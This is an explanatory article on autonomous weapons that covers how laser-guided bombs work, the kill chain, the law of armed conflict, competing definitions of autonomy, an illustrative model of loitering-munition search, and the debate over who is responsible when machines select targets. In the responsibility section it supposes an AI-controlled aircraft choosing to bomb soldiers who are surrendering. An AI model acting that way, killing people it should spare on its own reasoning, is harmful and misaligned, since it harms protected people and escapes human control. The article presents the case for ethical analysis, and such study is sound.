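# Autonomous weapons that use language: smart bombs, machine judgement and meaningful human control

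## Guided weapons, targeting and the law of attack

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Selecting a target means deciding to attack a particular object or person, and engaging it means using force against it. A guided munition, or smart bomb, only corrects its own path to a target or aim point that a person has chosen. There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and about 30 countries have called for a ban. Many states ask that weapons stay under "meaningful human control", a disputed standard under which people must know enough about each use of force, influence it and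 answer for it.

For most of that time the debate concerned machines that recognise things such as a radar signal or the outline of a vehicle. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also take an order in plain words, describe a scene, give reasons and refuse. Whether that changes the debate depends on which part of an attack the software would carry out. This section begins with a weapon whose guidance system carries out very little of the attack.

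### How a laser-guided bomb works

An unguided bomb's path depends on the aircraft's speed and heading, the bomb's shape and the wind. A crew that releases it half a second late can miss by hundreds of feet. The Air & Space Forces Association's *The Emergence of Smart Bombs* (2010) gives 420 feet as the typical miss at the start of the Vietnam War. The US Air Force and Navy flew 871 sorties against a single railway and road bridge at Thanh Hoa in North Vietnam and lost 11 aircraft without bringing it down.

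The remedy was Paveway, a kit that Texas Instruments designed to bolt onto ordinary bombs. The Air Force first tried it in combat in 1968. Hill Air Force Base's *"Paveway II" Guided Bomb* (2007) describes one common later version as basically a 500-pound iron bomb with a laser seeker and movable control surfaces.

A person first picks an aim point and shines a laser on it. In the earliest version, an officer in the back seat of a fighter aimed the laser by hand, and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Texas Instruments BOLT-117 Laser Guided Bomb* records that officers had trouble holding the beam steady in flight. The light reflects off the target in a widening cone, almost a mile across at bombing altitude, and a second aircraft drops its bomb into that cone. The laser flashes at a coded rate, and crews set the same code in the bomb's seeker so that it tracks only their own laser.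 This also lets several aircraft attack different targets at once.

The bomb first falls unguided. Then the seeker in its nose picks up the reflection, and a correction loop begins:

1. The early seeker sat in a housing shaped like a badminton shuttlecock, which swung to face the oncoming air. The centre of its view was therefore the direction in which the bomb was actually travelling.
2. Behind the lens lies an array of light sensors. If the reflection falls off centre, some sensors receive more light than others, and the difference shows which way the bomb's line of travel departs from the line to the target.
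3. A small computer turns that error into a command to the fins, and the bomb turns.
4. When the reflection is back in the centre, the fins return to neutral until the next error appears.

The fins of the early kits could be either neutral or fully deflected. Engineers called this "bang-bang" guidance, after the noise of the switch, and it made the bomb zigzag. Paveway III, which the Air Force fielded in 1986, moved the fins in proportion to the error and flew more smoothly.

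This loop contains no information about bridges. The seeker responds to coded light, so if the operator's beam slips onto a hospital, the bomb will go to the hospital just as accurately. FAS's *Laser Guided Bombs* lists other ways the guidance can fail. Smoke can scatter the beam and create a false target, low cloud can hide the reflection, and turning the laser on too early can make the bomb turn down too soon and fall short. In the early system, the crew had to hold the beam on the target until impact, about 30 seconds after release.

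On 13 May 1972 American fighters dropped 26 laser-guided bombs on the Thanh Hoa bridge and knocked its western span off the abutment. (The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Getting Closer* dates the bridge's destruction to April. Crews did attack the bridge on 27 April, but cloud kept them from using laser-guided bombs, and the television-guided bombs they used instead did not bring down a span.) In the year from February 1972 the Air Force dropped more than 10,500 laser-guided bombs, and roughly half were direct hits.

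Hill Air Force Base credits the 500-pound version with hitting its targets 88 percent of the time in the 1991 Gulf War, while FAS reports that attackers dropped an average of four laser-guided bombs on each target in one sample from the same war. Both figures can be right, since a bomb can land where the crew aimed it and still leave the target working, or leave the crew unsure whether it is. Guidance also can't correct a badly chosen aim point. Bateman and Stern (2026), in *How Smart Bombs Enable Dumb Wars*, a conversation about Stern's book on the Paveway, observe that a precise weapon is "only as precise as the intelligence you have". If an analyst mistakes a school for a barracks, a guidance kit makes the mistake more lethal because the bomb lands closer to the school.

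Later smart bombs worked without a laser. The Joint Direct Attack Munition, first used in combat over Kosovo in 1999, steers by satellite signals to coordinates that people load before the aircraft takes off or during its flight. A person still chooses the aim point, but nobody has to watch it while the bomb falls.

### The steps of an attack

Dropping the bomb is a late stage in a longer process. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that within three decades a military would be able to "find, fix or track, and target" any moving object on the planet. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts how the phrase became an unofficial slogan and later gained two more verbs, "engage" and "assess". The six verbs are now official doctrine, and soldiers call them the kill chain. The table below regroups them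 in plainer words and splits "engage" in two, because releasing a bomb and guiding it are different jobs.

| Step | What it involves | Who did it at Thanh Hoa in May 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Noticing something that may be worth attacking | Planners: the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ranked the bridge 14th on their list of targets early in the war |
| Identify | Confirming what it is and where it is, and keeping track of it | Planners beforehand, crews on the day |
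| Decide | Checking legal and other restrictions, estimating civilian harm, choosing a weapon, approving the attack | Commanders and their staffs |
| Release | Dropping the bomb where it can still reach the target | Aircrews |
| Guide | Bringing the bomb to the aim point | A crew member with a laser, together with the seeker and fins |
| Assess | Finding out what the attack achieved | Air Force reviewers, who expected rail traffic to stop for several months |

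Laser-guided munitions performed only the guidance step, and they needed a person to keep marking the point they steered toward. The directive on autonomous weapons excludes them because an operator guides them manually.

The people in the right-hand column did not all know the same things. FAS notes that a pilot who releases a laser-guided bomb may never see the target, only the aim point that someone else's laser indicates. Often, one person approves the strike and another releases the weapon. An older edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes two procedures. For a fixed target like a bridge, staff usually plan three or four days ahead, the commander of the whole force approves the mission, and authority to engage then passes to the crew. For an unexpected target, the same steps may have to fit into minutes. Staff must still confirm its identity,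 check it against the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate the harm to civilians and obtain approval. Deciding can take longer than any other step. But when an armed drone finds a target with its own camera, the doctrine allows the attack to go ahead without lengthy coordination and approval.

The U.S. Air Force revised this doctrine on 1 May 2026. The changes include new requirements for reducing and responding to civilian harm (U.S. Air Force, *Doctrine Quarterly*, 2026).

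### The rules and the people they bind

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits whom and what a force may attack and how. Its main treaty on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but much of it also binds states as customary law. An essay published on The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, compares American, British and NATO policies on military AI and finds that they express the same legal standard in different words. Three rules apply to every attack.

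**Distinction** requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. The Thanh Hoa bridge qualified because it carried the railway that supplied the war in the south. An identical bridge used only by farmers going to market would not qualify, so appearance alone does not establish whether an object is a military objective.

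**Proportionality** applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, a lone sniper firing from the roof of a full apartment block is a lawful target, but using a 2,000-pound bomb that would bring down the building and kill the families inside would be unlawful. The law gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage, so lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time.

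**Precautions** are the practical steps that attackers must take to spare civilians: verifying the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce the harm, giving warning where circumstances permit, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The 1972 raid on North Vietnam's largest power plant is an example, though it came before the Protocol. The plant stood near the dam of the Lang Chi reservoir, and guided bombs allowed the Air Force to hit the plant without damaging the dam. Laser guidance also lets the operator redirect a bomb after release. If a bus drives onto a bridge while the bomb is in the air, the operator can swing the beam towards open water, and the bomb will follow as far as it can still turn.

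NATO allies disagree on some targeting terms. The United States has entered a reservation against the definition of distinction in *AJP-3.9*, the alliance's targeting doctrine, and another against the definition of a target, which it considers too broad.

All three rules apply to people and the states they serve. The Protocol places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and it makes commanders answerable for violations by subordinates that they knew of, or should have known of, and did not try to stop. A Paveway bomb has no duties, so only the people who use it can break the law. The law is much less definite about the machines those people may rely on. ABC 17 News reports that it makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions and their consequences but sets no other explicit limit on where in the kill chain a force may use AI.

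### Classifiers and language models

Two kinds of software could take on more of these steps. A classifier is a neural network, a program that learns from examples, and engineers train it on images with labels from a fixed list, such as tank, lorry, bus and bridge. For a new image it computes a probability for each label, P(label | image), and it can only return labels on the list. If nobody listed ambulances, it will label an ambulance as a lorry or a bus, or give every label a low score. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word given all the text so far, P(next | text so far), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training gets it to follow instructions, and because its output is text, it can write out intermediate steps before an answer or issue commands to other software. A vision-language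 model also takes images, which it converts into numbers and processes alongside the words. A user can therefore ask it about something no engineer put on a list, such as whether the people on the bridge appear to be carrying a stretcher, though the answer may read well and still be wrong. Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* draws the same contrast, and describes generative systems as more flexible than pattern recognisers but less tested in battle, less transparent and prone to confident errors.

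Armed forces are already using software more in targeting. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that allows greater use of AI in designating targets. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports that American commanders insist AI will support the kill chain and not control it, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told the Senate that "humans make decisions". But "support" could include finding and identifying targets and much of the work of deciding, leaving a person to approve the result. Which of these steps may a machine take, and does it matter that the machine can reason in words?

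## What separates a smart bomb from a weapon that decides

In the 1991 Gulf War, a person picked each target for American smart bombs, and the bomb only steered to it. Television showed footage from the bombs as they dived onto their targets, which gave "the creepy sense that the death machine knew exactly what it was doing", according to a review in the *Voice Literary Supplement* (1992).

In *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991), a history of how armies have transferred mental work from people to machines, Manuel De Landa called laser-guided bombs "smart" and kept "intelligent" for a type of weapon that barely existed yet. Warner (1993) explains the difference in a review of the book for *Technology Review*. A laser-guided bomb follows a beam. A cruise missile is more sophisticated, since it compares the ground below with radar maps in its memory and adjusts its course, but it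 is still only smart because it doesn't choose its target. An intelligent weapon would assess threats, identify targets, and decide whether, when and how to attack.

De Landa gave two early examples. PROWLER was an unmanned tank with cameras and guns. BRAVE 3000 was a drone that flew into enemy airspace, provoked radars into transmitting and homed in on them, "in a sense 'deciding' to destroy a particular radar station on its own".

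De Landa also distinguishes between giving a machine an advisory role, in which it recommends and a person decides, and an executive role, in which it decides and acts. A passage in Street Tech's review of *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* warns that expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's rules, could "cease to be mere mechanical advisers and become endowed with executive capabilities". A chapter outline of the book places weapons that hunt for targets at the end of a much older military effort to eliminate judgement.

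The two distinctions don't always coincide, and the later debate has often confused them. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) points out that "autonomy" can refer to how much a person supervises the machine, how complex the machine is, or which task it performs. A landmine is very simple, yet no person decides when it explodes. A chess computer is far more complex, but its task is harmless. Warner made a related point about De Land's examples. BRAVE 3000 looked more likely to work because it could find a radar by its transmissions, whereas PROWLER would have had to identify the important features in battlefield video. Engineers succeed, Warner wrote, by "narrowing the definition of success". A machine could therefore take an executive role with very little intelligence, as long as its targets were easy to recognise.

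### Definitions in Washington, Geneva and Beijing

Official definitions mostly follow the role. The most detailed come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets by itself after activation. Some of these weapons are operator-supervised, meaning they are designed to let a person step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

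These definitions depend on the word "select". The Department of Defense defines target selection as "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, draw an operator's attention to them, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and home in, as long as the operator chooses what to attack.

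The operator can also choose a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank, doesn't qualify. If an operator orders an attack on the four tanks now crossing a ford, the missile may select which of them it hits and still count as semi-autonomous, but it is autonomous if the order is to attack any tank of that model in the valley.

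Homing missiles that lock on after launch are harder to classify. Such a missile leaves the aircraft before its seeker has detected anything, then homes on what the seeker finds when it switches on. The Department of Defense classes it as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics and procedures that maximise the chance that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view at that moment. The same missile could therefore count as autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how a crew fires it.

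The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles. Besides laser-guided bombs, it excludes wire-guided missiles, which trail a thin cable that carries the gunner's steering commands.

A weapon's classification affects whether it needs senior review. Every weapon the directive covers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", the American standard, but most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at objects rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases.

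The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same core test but covers more weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, a signal from its surroundings triggers the strike when it matches a "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where (ICRC, 2026). The weapon can be crude and need not contain any AI, so mines count, as do some loitering munitions, which wait over an area and dive on a target, and the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles. Autonomy in navigation, or in "locking on" to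 a target that somebody has already defined, does not make a weapon autonomous.

Scharre and Horowitz think a definition that covers large numbers of existing weapons is "almost certainly wrong". They argue that the public is concerned about future machines and that a definition should capture what is new in them. By their count, at least 30 countries already had defensive weapons with supervised autonomous modes in 2015, and hardly anyone was campaigning against those. But the broader definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is useful because it lets us treat experience with existing weapons as evidence. The ICRC observes that armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, keep civilians out of the area, often fix the weapon in one place and almost always have an operator watching. Mines are the exception, and they did enough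 harm that states wrote treaties about them.

China's definition is much narrower. In a position paper for the CCW talks in 2018, it listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, no human intervenes or has control during the whole task, nobody can terminate it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. A weapon would need all five, so a manufacturer could avoid a ban based on this definition by adding an off switch. A landmine arguably has the first four but does not learn. CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* finds no evidence of self-learning, fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, so such a ban would prohibit very little that any army owns.

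### Seven weapons compared

The table below orders seven weapons roughly by how much is still undecided when people launch or activate them. The last two columns apply the American and Red Cross definitions to each weapon. Neither body has published a ruling on every weapon listed.

| Weapon | Who fixes the target, and how specifically | How long the weapon then acts | Chance to stop it | US directive | Red Cross |
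|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided bomb | A crew member: this object, under the beam | About 30 seconds | Good: move the beam | Not covered | Not autonomous |
| Satellite-guided bomb | A planner or crew: this point on the ground | A minute or so of fall | Normally none after release | At most semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Missile that locks on after launch | A pilot: this aircraft, ship or formation | Seconds to minutes | Generally none | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous if the target is pre-defined |
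| SPICE-250 with automatic target recognition | A pilot: this object, which software recognises on arrival | Minutes | Some, while the data link works | Semi-autonomous when used this way | Not autonomous when used this way |
| Phalanx ship defence in autonomous mode | The ship's crew: a class, fast objects approaching the ship | Seconds per engagement, but the mode can stay on for hours | Some: a person can switch it off | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous |
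| Harpy loitering munition | A planner: a class, radars of listed types within an area | Up to nine hours | None, in most accounts | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Landmine | Nobody picks an object: whatever sets off the fuse at this spot | Months to decades | None, short of clearing it | Not covered | Autonomous |

The missile in the third row can be an air-to-air weapon such as the American AIM-120, whose radar seeker refines its path toward an enemy aircraft. Lipton (2023), in *The New York Times*, quotes Paul Scharre comparing such munitions to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect". The person who fires the missile can't call it back, but did choose the particular aircraft it pursues.

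The SPICE-250 is a glide bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, which announced in 2019 that it had added software to recognise targets. According to Rafael, the pilot assigns a target to each bomb during the flight, the bomb flies to the area, and the software compares the view from its camera with what it has learned about that target. The software only has to find a target that a person has already chosen. If a pilot instead loaded a description of a type of vehicle and told the bomb to hit the first one it found, the same software would select the target, and the weapon would be autonomous under both definitions without any change to its hardware.

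Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that fires at missiles in the last seconds before they hit a ship. The American Security Project says that in autonomous mode it selects targets by radar, analyses how threatening they are and fires by itself. Its target description is broad enough that a friendly aircraft diving towards the ship could fit it. The danger is limited because the gun covers only a small space around the ship, where few harmless objects move fast enough to be mistaken for a missile, and because a crew that knows what is flying nearby can turn off autonomous mode.

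Ranking the weapons in the table by complexity would give a different order. The SPICE-250 has the most capable recognition software of them but, as Rafael describes its use, does not change the pilot's choice of target. The landmine has no software, and the person who lays it chooses only the place. The American directive omits both the landmine and the laser-guided bomb, although the two have almost nothing in common in terms of human control.

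### Is there a line at all?

Some people doubt that a line can be drawn anywhere in such a series, because the user of a weapon always supplies a description and the machine finds whatever fits it. For a laser-guided bomb the description is "the light that flashes at this code". For a satellite-guided bomb it is "whatever stands at these coordinates", for Phalanx "anything fast that is approaching the ship", and for the Harpy "any radar in this area with one of these signals". On this view the person selects and the machine executes in every case, including the landmine, so De Landa was right to put "deciding" in quotation marks.

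This is a serious objection, and both sides agree on part of it. The ICRC, which wants new restrictions on autonomous weapons, also rejects the idea that a machine decides to attack. It holds that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. Specific descriptions can also be wrong. In May 1999 American satellite-guided bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. By the American account, the bombs hit the location planners had chosen, but the planners were looking for a Yugoslav arms agency and had put it at the wrong place on the map.

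Target descriptions differ greatly in how narrowly they define what a weapon can attack. "Whatever stands at these coordinates" normally fits one building, which staff can study for days beforehand. "Any radar in this area with one of these signals" may fit several radars, including some that arrive after launch. The number of objects that could fit depends on how broad the description is, how large an area the weapon searches, and how long it searches. If only one object can fit, the machine has nothing left to select. As the number grows, the choice depends more on the weapon's sensors and on chance. The user still decides to attack something of a certain kind, but not exactly which object, where or when.

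The circumstances of an attack matter as well as the number of objects that fit, because the rules of proportionality and precaution require attackers to consider the particular place and moment. A radar on an empty hill gives off the same signal as the same model of radar beside an apartment block. A commander who knows which radar the weapon will hit can find out about the apartment block, but one who knows only the type cannot, even if every radar of that type is a lawful target.

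### The Harpy, worked through

The Israeli Harpy is a good test of this distinction because an older weapon, the American HARM missile, does almost the same job. Both destroy the radars of surface-to-air missile batteries. People direct a homing missile such as HARM at a target, and it has only a short flight in which to find it. Brookings' *Loitering Munitions Preview the Autonomous Future of Warfare* quotes Scharre's description of loitering munitions, such as the Harpy, as able to "search for, decide to engage, and engage targets on their own", with no human able to intervene.

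A HARM attack typically begins when an aircraft detects a radar. The crew launches the missile at that radar, and the missile follows the signal to its source. The radar's operators can often save themselves by switching off, since the missile will be gone in a few minutes. The Harpy takes away this defence:

1. Before launch, planners load a list of radar signals and set an area to search. They need not know where any radar is, or whether one is there.
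2. The munition flies to the area and circles. CEPA gives its endurance as up to nine hours.
3. A receiver picks up radar transmissions and compares each with the list.
4. When a signal matches, the munition dives at the source and explodes.

Radar operators who want to survive must now keep their radars off for hours, and a radar that is off can't guide missiles at aircraft. The weapon's long search therefore provides much of its military value, but it is also the source of the concern about control.

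The following numbers are purely illustrative and do not describe any real battlefield or the tested performance of either weapon. Suppose that there are four radars with matching signals for every 1,000 square kilometres, and that each transmits briefly and at random, on average once every two hours. The expected number of matching radars that transmit within the weapon's search is then

N = d × A × (1 − e^(−rT))

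where d is the number of matching radars per square kilometre, A the area in square kilometres, r the average number of transmissions per hour and T the time in hours. The part in brackets is the chance that any one radar transmits at least once while the weapon is searching.

| Illustrative case | Homing missile | Harpy, wide search | Harpy, narrow search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area within reach of the seeker | 50 km² | 2,000 km² | 100 km² |
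| Time | 2 minutes | 6 hours | 30 minutes |
| Matching radars in the area (d × A) | 0.2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Chance that each one transmits | 1.7% | 95% | 22% |
| Expected candidates (N) | 0.003 | 7.6 | 0.09 |

For the homing missile, N counts only radars other than the one at which the pilot fired. Such a stray candidate would appear in about one launch in 300. A Harpy on a wide search has no intended radar, and seven or eight candidates will probably transmit before it runs out of time. It will dive on one of them, probably the first it detects, and no one can predict which. If two of the eight are close to homes and all are equally likely to transmit first, the planner has accepted a one in four chance of an attack near homes without knowing that those two radars exist.

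The narrow search uses the same munition and the same list of signals, but its shorter time and smaller area together cut the expected number of candidates by a factor of about 86. The planner could reduce the number further by taking signals off the list. If reconnaissance had found one radar inside the smaller area, and the planner launched the Harpy to destroy it, the Harpy would work much like a slow homing missile. An American lawyer could plausibly call that use semi-autonomous, since the procedures would make it likely that the only matching target was the one a person had selected. The wide search couldn't qualify, because a type of radar is not a specific target group.

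In the model, all radars transmit equally often, which leaves out an important danger. Military crews who fear attack transmit as little as they can, while an airport radar may run all day. If a mistake in the list made an airport radar match, the Harpy would probably find it before any of the eight military ones. A single wrong match can matter more than the total number of matches, and a longer search makes a wrong match more likely.

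The objection is right that these quantities vary continuously and that no component inside a weapon marks the point where selection passes to the machine, but not every line is arbitrary. Directive 3000.09 distinguishes between particular targets and kinds of target, and someone can apply that distinction by asking before launch which targets the weapon will attack. The pilot who fires a HARM can answer by pointing to a radar on a display, but the planner of the wide search can't identify the targets in advance.

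### Cases that move across the line

An attack can be easy to classify at launch but harder to classify by the time the weapons arrive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation is a specific target group, but when the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. This raises the question of whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one.

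The original selection of a formation can become much less specific within minutes. A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres away after 20 minutes, so the formation's members could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Unless the drones can tell those tanks from others of the same model, "that formation" has become "any such tank within 10 kilometres". The directive requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of commander and operator, and otherwise to stop or request more input. But it doesn't limit how far a group may spread before it ceases to be a group, and Just Security asks the Pentagon to set such a limit.

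Other weapons are hard to classify because users can choose how much of their autonomy to switch on. The Altius drones of the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets by themselves, and the company markets them as supervised by an operator. But in 2023 its chief executive said that a person must make the final call on each attack, which would make them semi-autonomous in use. STM, which makes the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, says that a human operator performs its strike missions from start to finish. Yet a 2021 UN report described the drone's possible use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously, which STM disputes.

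The wording of the directive makes such cases harder to classify. An autonomous weapon is one that "can" select and engage targets by itself, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one that its makers or users "intend" to engage only selected targets. A drone that can select targets but operates under a rule against doing so seems to meet both definitions. For senior review, the Pentagon goes by a weapon's intended modes, so a weapon with even one autonomous mode goes through the process for autonomous weapons. But outsiders rarely learn what the modes and rules are. In *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions*, Watts and Bode found public information on these weapons vague and sometimes contradictory, and they caution that the rules forces follow when operating them are also uncertain.

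That uncertainty extends to how common autonomous weapons are. According to CNAS (2014), the Harpy was then the only weapon in use that searched a wide area and attacked by itself. CNAS found it odd that other countries hadn't built equivalents, given that the technology was fairly simple. Russia has since deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets with no operator involved. Just Security treats the V2U as an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) says it is the closest anyone has come, but that no country has yet fielded a drone that can plan a whole mission from a general goal. The two assessments use different standards. A weapon can meet the Pentagon's test without planning its own mission, as the Harpy did decades ago.

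After the White House ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 in June 2026, CSIS analysts argued that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs the drones, as well as the drones themselves. The Red Cross definition leaves out decision-support systems, which find or recommend targets, because a person still decides. But suppose a program picks a building, sends its coordinates to a satellite-guided bomb and orders the release, and nobody approves any of it. The bomb is still only a smart bomb, because it steers to coordinates that something else supplied. Scharre and Horowitz count the launching platform, the sensors and the targeting process as parts of a weapon system, so by their measure the program and the bomb together are an autonomous weapon.

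## Why human control is demanded and what makes it meaningful

A weapon that selects its own targets may still select lawful ones, so its autonomy alone is not a reason to object to it. Many who do object worry about blame. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) puts a possible "accountability gap" first among the motives for demanding human control. This gap would arise if an autonomous weapon killed people it should have spared and nobody could fairly be held responsible.

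### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, worked this argument out in detail. He imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knew the situation and had reasons for what it did, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom we should try instead, and argues as follows:

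1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. Without that, we treat our enemies "like vermin", and their relatives never learn who killed them or why.
2. Nobody can fairly blame the programmers. They may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets. More importantly, a machine that learns can make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
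3. Nobody can fairly blame the commander. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, but a shell does not choose its target. The more the machine really chooses, the less the officer controls the result.
4. Nobody can blame the machine, because blame makes sense only for something that we could punish, and punishment requires the capacity to suffer.
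5. It is therefore unethical to send such machines to war.

Sparrow compares intelligent weapons to child soldiers. Children act independently enough that their commanders don't fully control them, but understand too little to be responsible for what they do. He expects intelligent weapons to remain in the same position for the foreseeable future. An army could decide that the commander is always held responsible, but it would then sometimes punish officers for things they could not control.

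He exempts the homing munitions and cruise missiles of his own time from the argument. He writes that they "remain analogous to other long-range weapons that may go awry", so whoever fires them is responsible.

### How well the premises hold up

In his opening premise, Sparrow objects only to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that some deaths will have no culprit. His critics therefore need to show only that there usually is one.

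One weakness in the premise about programmers is that when a manufacturer warns the buyer about a limitation, responsibility passes to the buyer and does not disappear. The comparison with parents depends on the age of the child. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, uses the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. A father lets his four-year-old walk ahead in a park because years of teaching and correction have made him confident that she will stop at the road. With a neighbour's child, he would have to stay within reach. On this view, designing and testing a weapon is a way of controlling it. A newly tested weapon seems closer to the four-year-old than to a grown child who has left home, since engineers set its purpose and decide when it is ready. The comparison is less reassuring if the weapon keeps learning in the field, because it is then no longer the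 version that was tested.

Most replies concern the commander. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that in almost all cases some people will obviously be responsible for deploying the weapon and for everything that follows. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) reasons that politicians and commanders are morally responsible for the unjust harm a weapon does if they used it when they knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable. Someone who lights a bonfire on a dry, windy day is responsible if a house burns down, even though the wind determined which house it was. Similarly, a commander who did not control a particular killing can still be at fault for taking the risk.

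This reply works only if the risk was unreasonable. Suppose a weapon made no serious errors in ten thousand trials and the commander had good grounds to trust those trials, but the weapon still bombed the surrendering soldiers. Nobody was reckless, so Sparrow can still ask who is to blame.

Some philosophers would deal with such cases by having a person accept responsibility beforehand. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone receive the prestige of a high office in return for accepting responsibility for what the machine does, even if that person has no other link to its actions. Taddeo and Blanchard, whom *A Moral Bind?* quotes, describe a "moral gambit" in which people who go ahead with such weapons despite the uncertainty accept moral responsibility for effects they did not foresee. Either arrangement would guarantee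 that there is someone to blame and give that person a strong reason for caution. It is less clear that the blame would be fair, because although people can agree to pay for damage they did not cause, it's hard to see how they could agree to be guilty of it.

The gap is harder to close in criminal law. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) point out that a conviction for an international crime requires intent or knowledge. A commander could plead that the weapon made a bizarre perceptual error, engineers that they had only a limited part in the decision, and testers that they could not have anticipated every battlefield. All of these pleas might be true. State compensation would not close the gap, because paying for damage and punishing a wrongdoer serve different purposes. Seumas Miller denies that there is a moral gap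 but leaves open whether there is a legal one, so both accounts could be right.

Sparrow's critics mostly accept his premise about the machine, but it creates a difficulty for his own argument. Sparrow holds that an agent acts autonomously when its actions come from its own ends, and that this releases other people from responsibility. Seumas Miller argues that AI systems have no intentions, cannot respond to moral reasons as such, and get their ends from the people who program them. If Miller is right, the machine's "choices" don't release anyone from responsibility. Sparrow's best answer is his comparison with child soldiers, who have ends of their own without being fully responsible. Yet people blame the adults who send children into battle, and recruiting children under 15 is a war crime. Miller's argument would be harder to apply to a machine that learned aims nobody had intended.

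### Sharing responsibility

Seumas Miller's theory of collective responsibility is meant to answer the worry that, because modern attacks involve many people, responsibility becomes so thinly spread that nobody really has any. In one of his examples, a soldier sees a man digging, apparently to plant a bomb. A drone sends back close-up images, a crew analyses them and concludes that he is planting one, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each does a different thing, but each acts believing that together they will achieve a shared end. On Miller's account, each person is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the man's death.

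Armed forces can also create responsibility by writing duties into people's roles and making them liable if they fail. An analyst whose job includes verifying the software's recommendations can be at fault for not doing so. For very bad outcomes, Miller would consider criminal liability for a whole unit, with heavier punishment for commanders than for their subordinates. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), from the American defence institute DKI APCSS, similarly holds that any accountability gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and is not inherent in AI.

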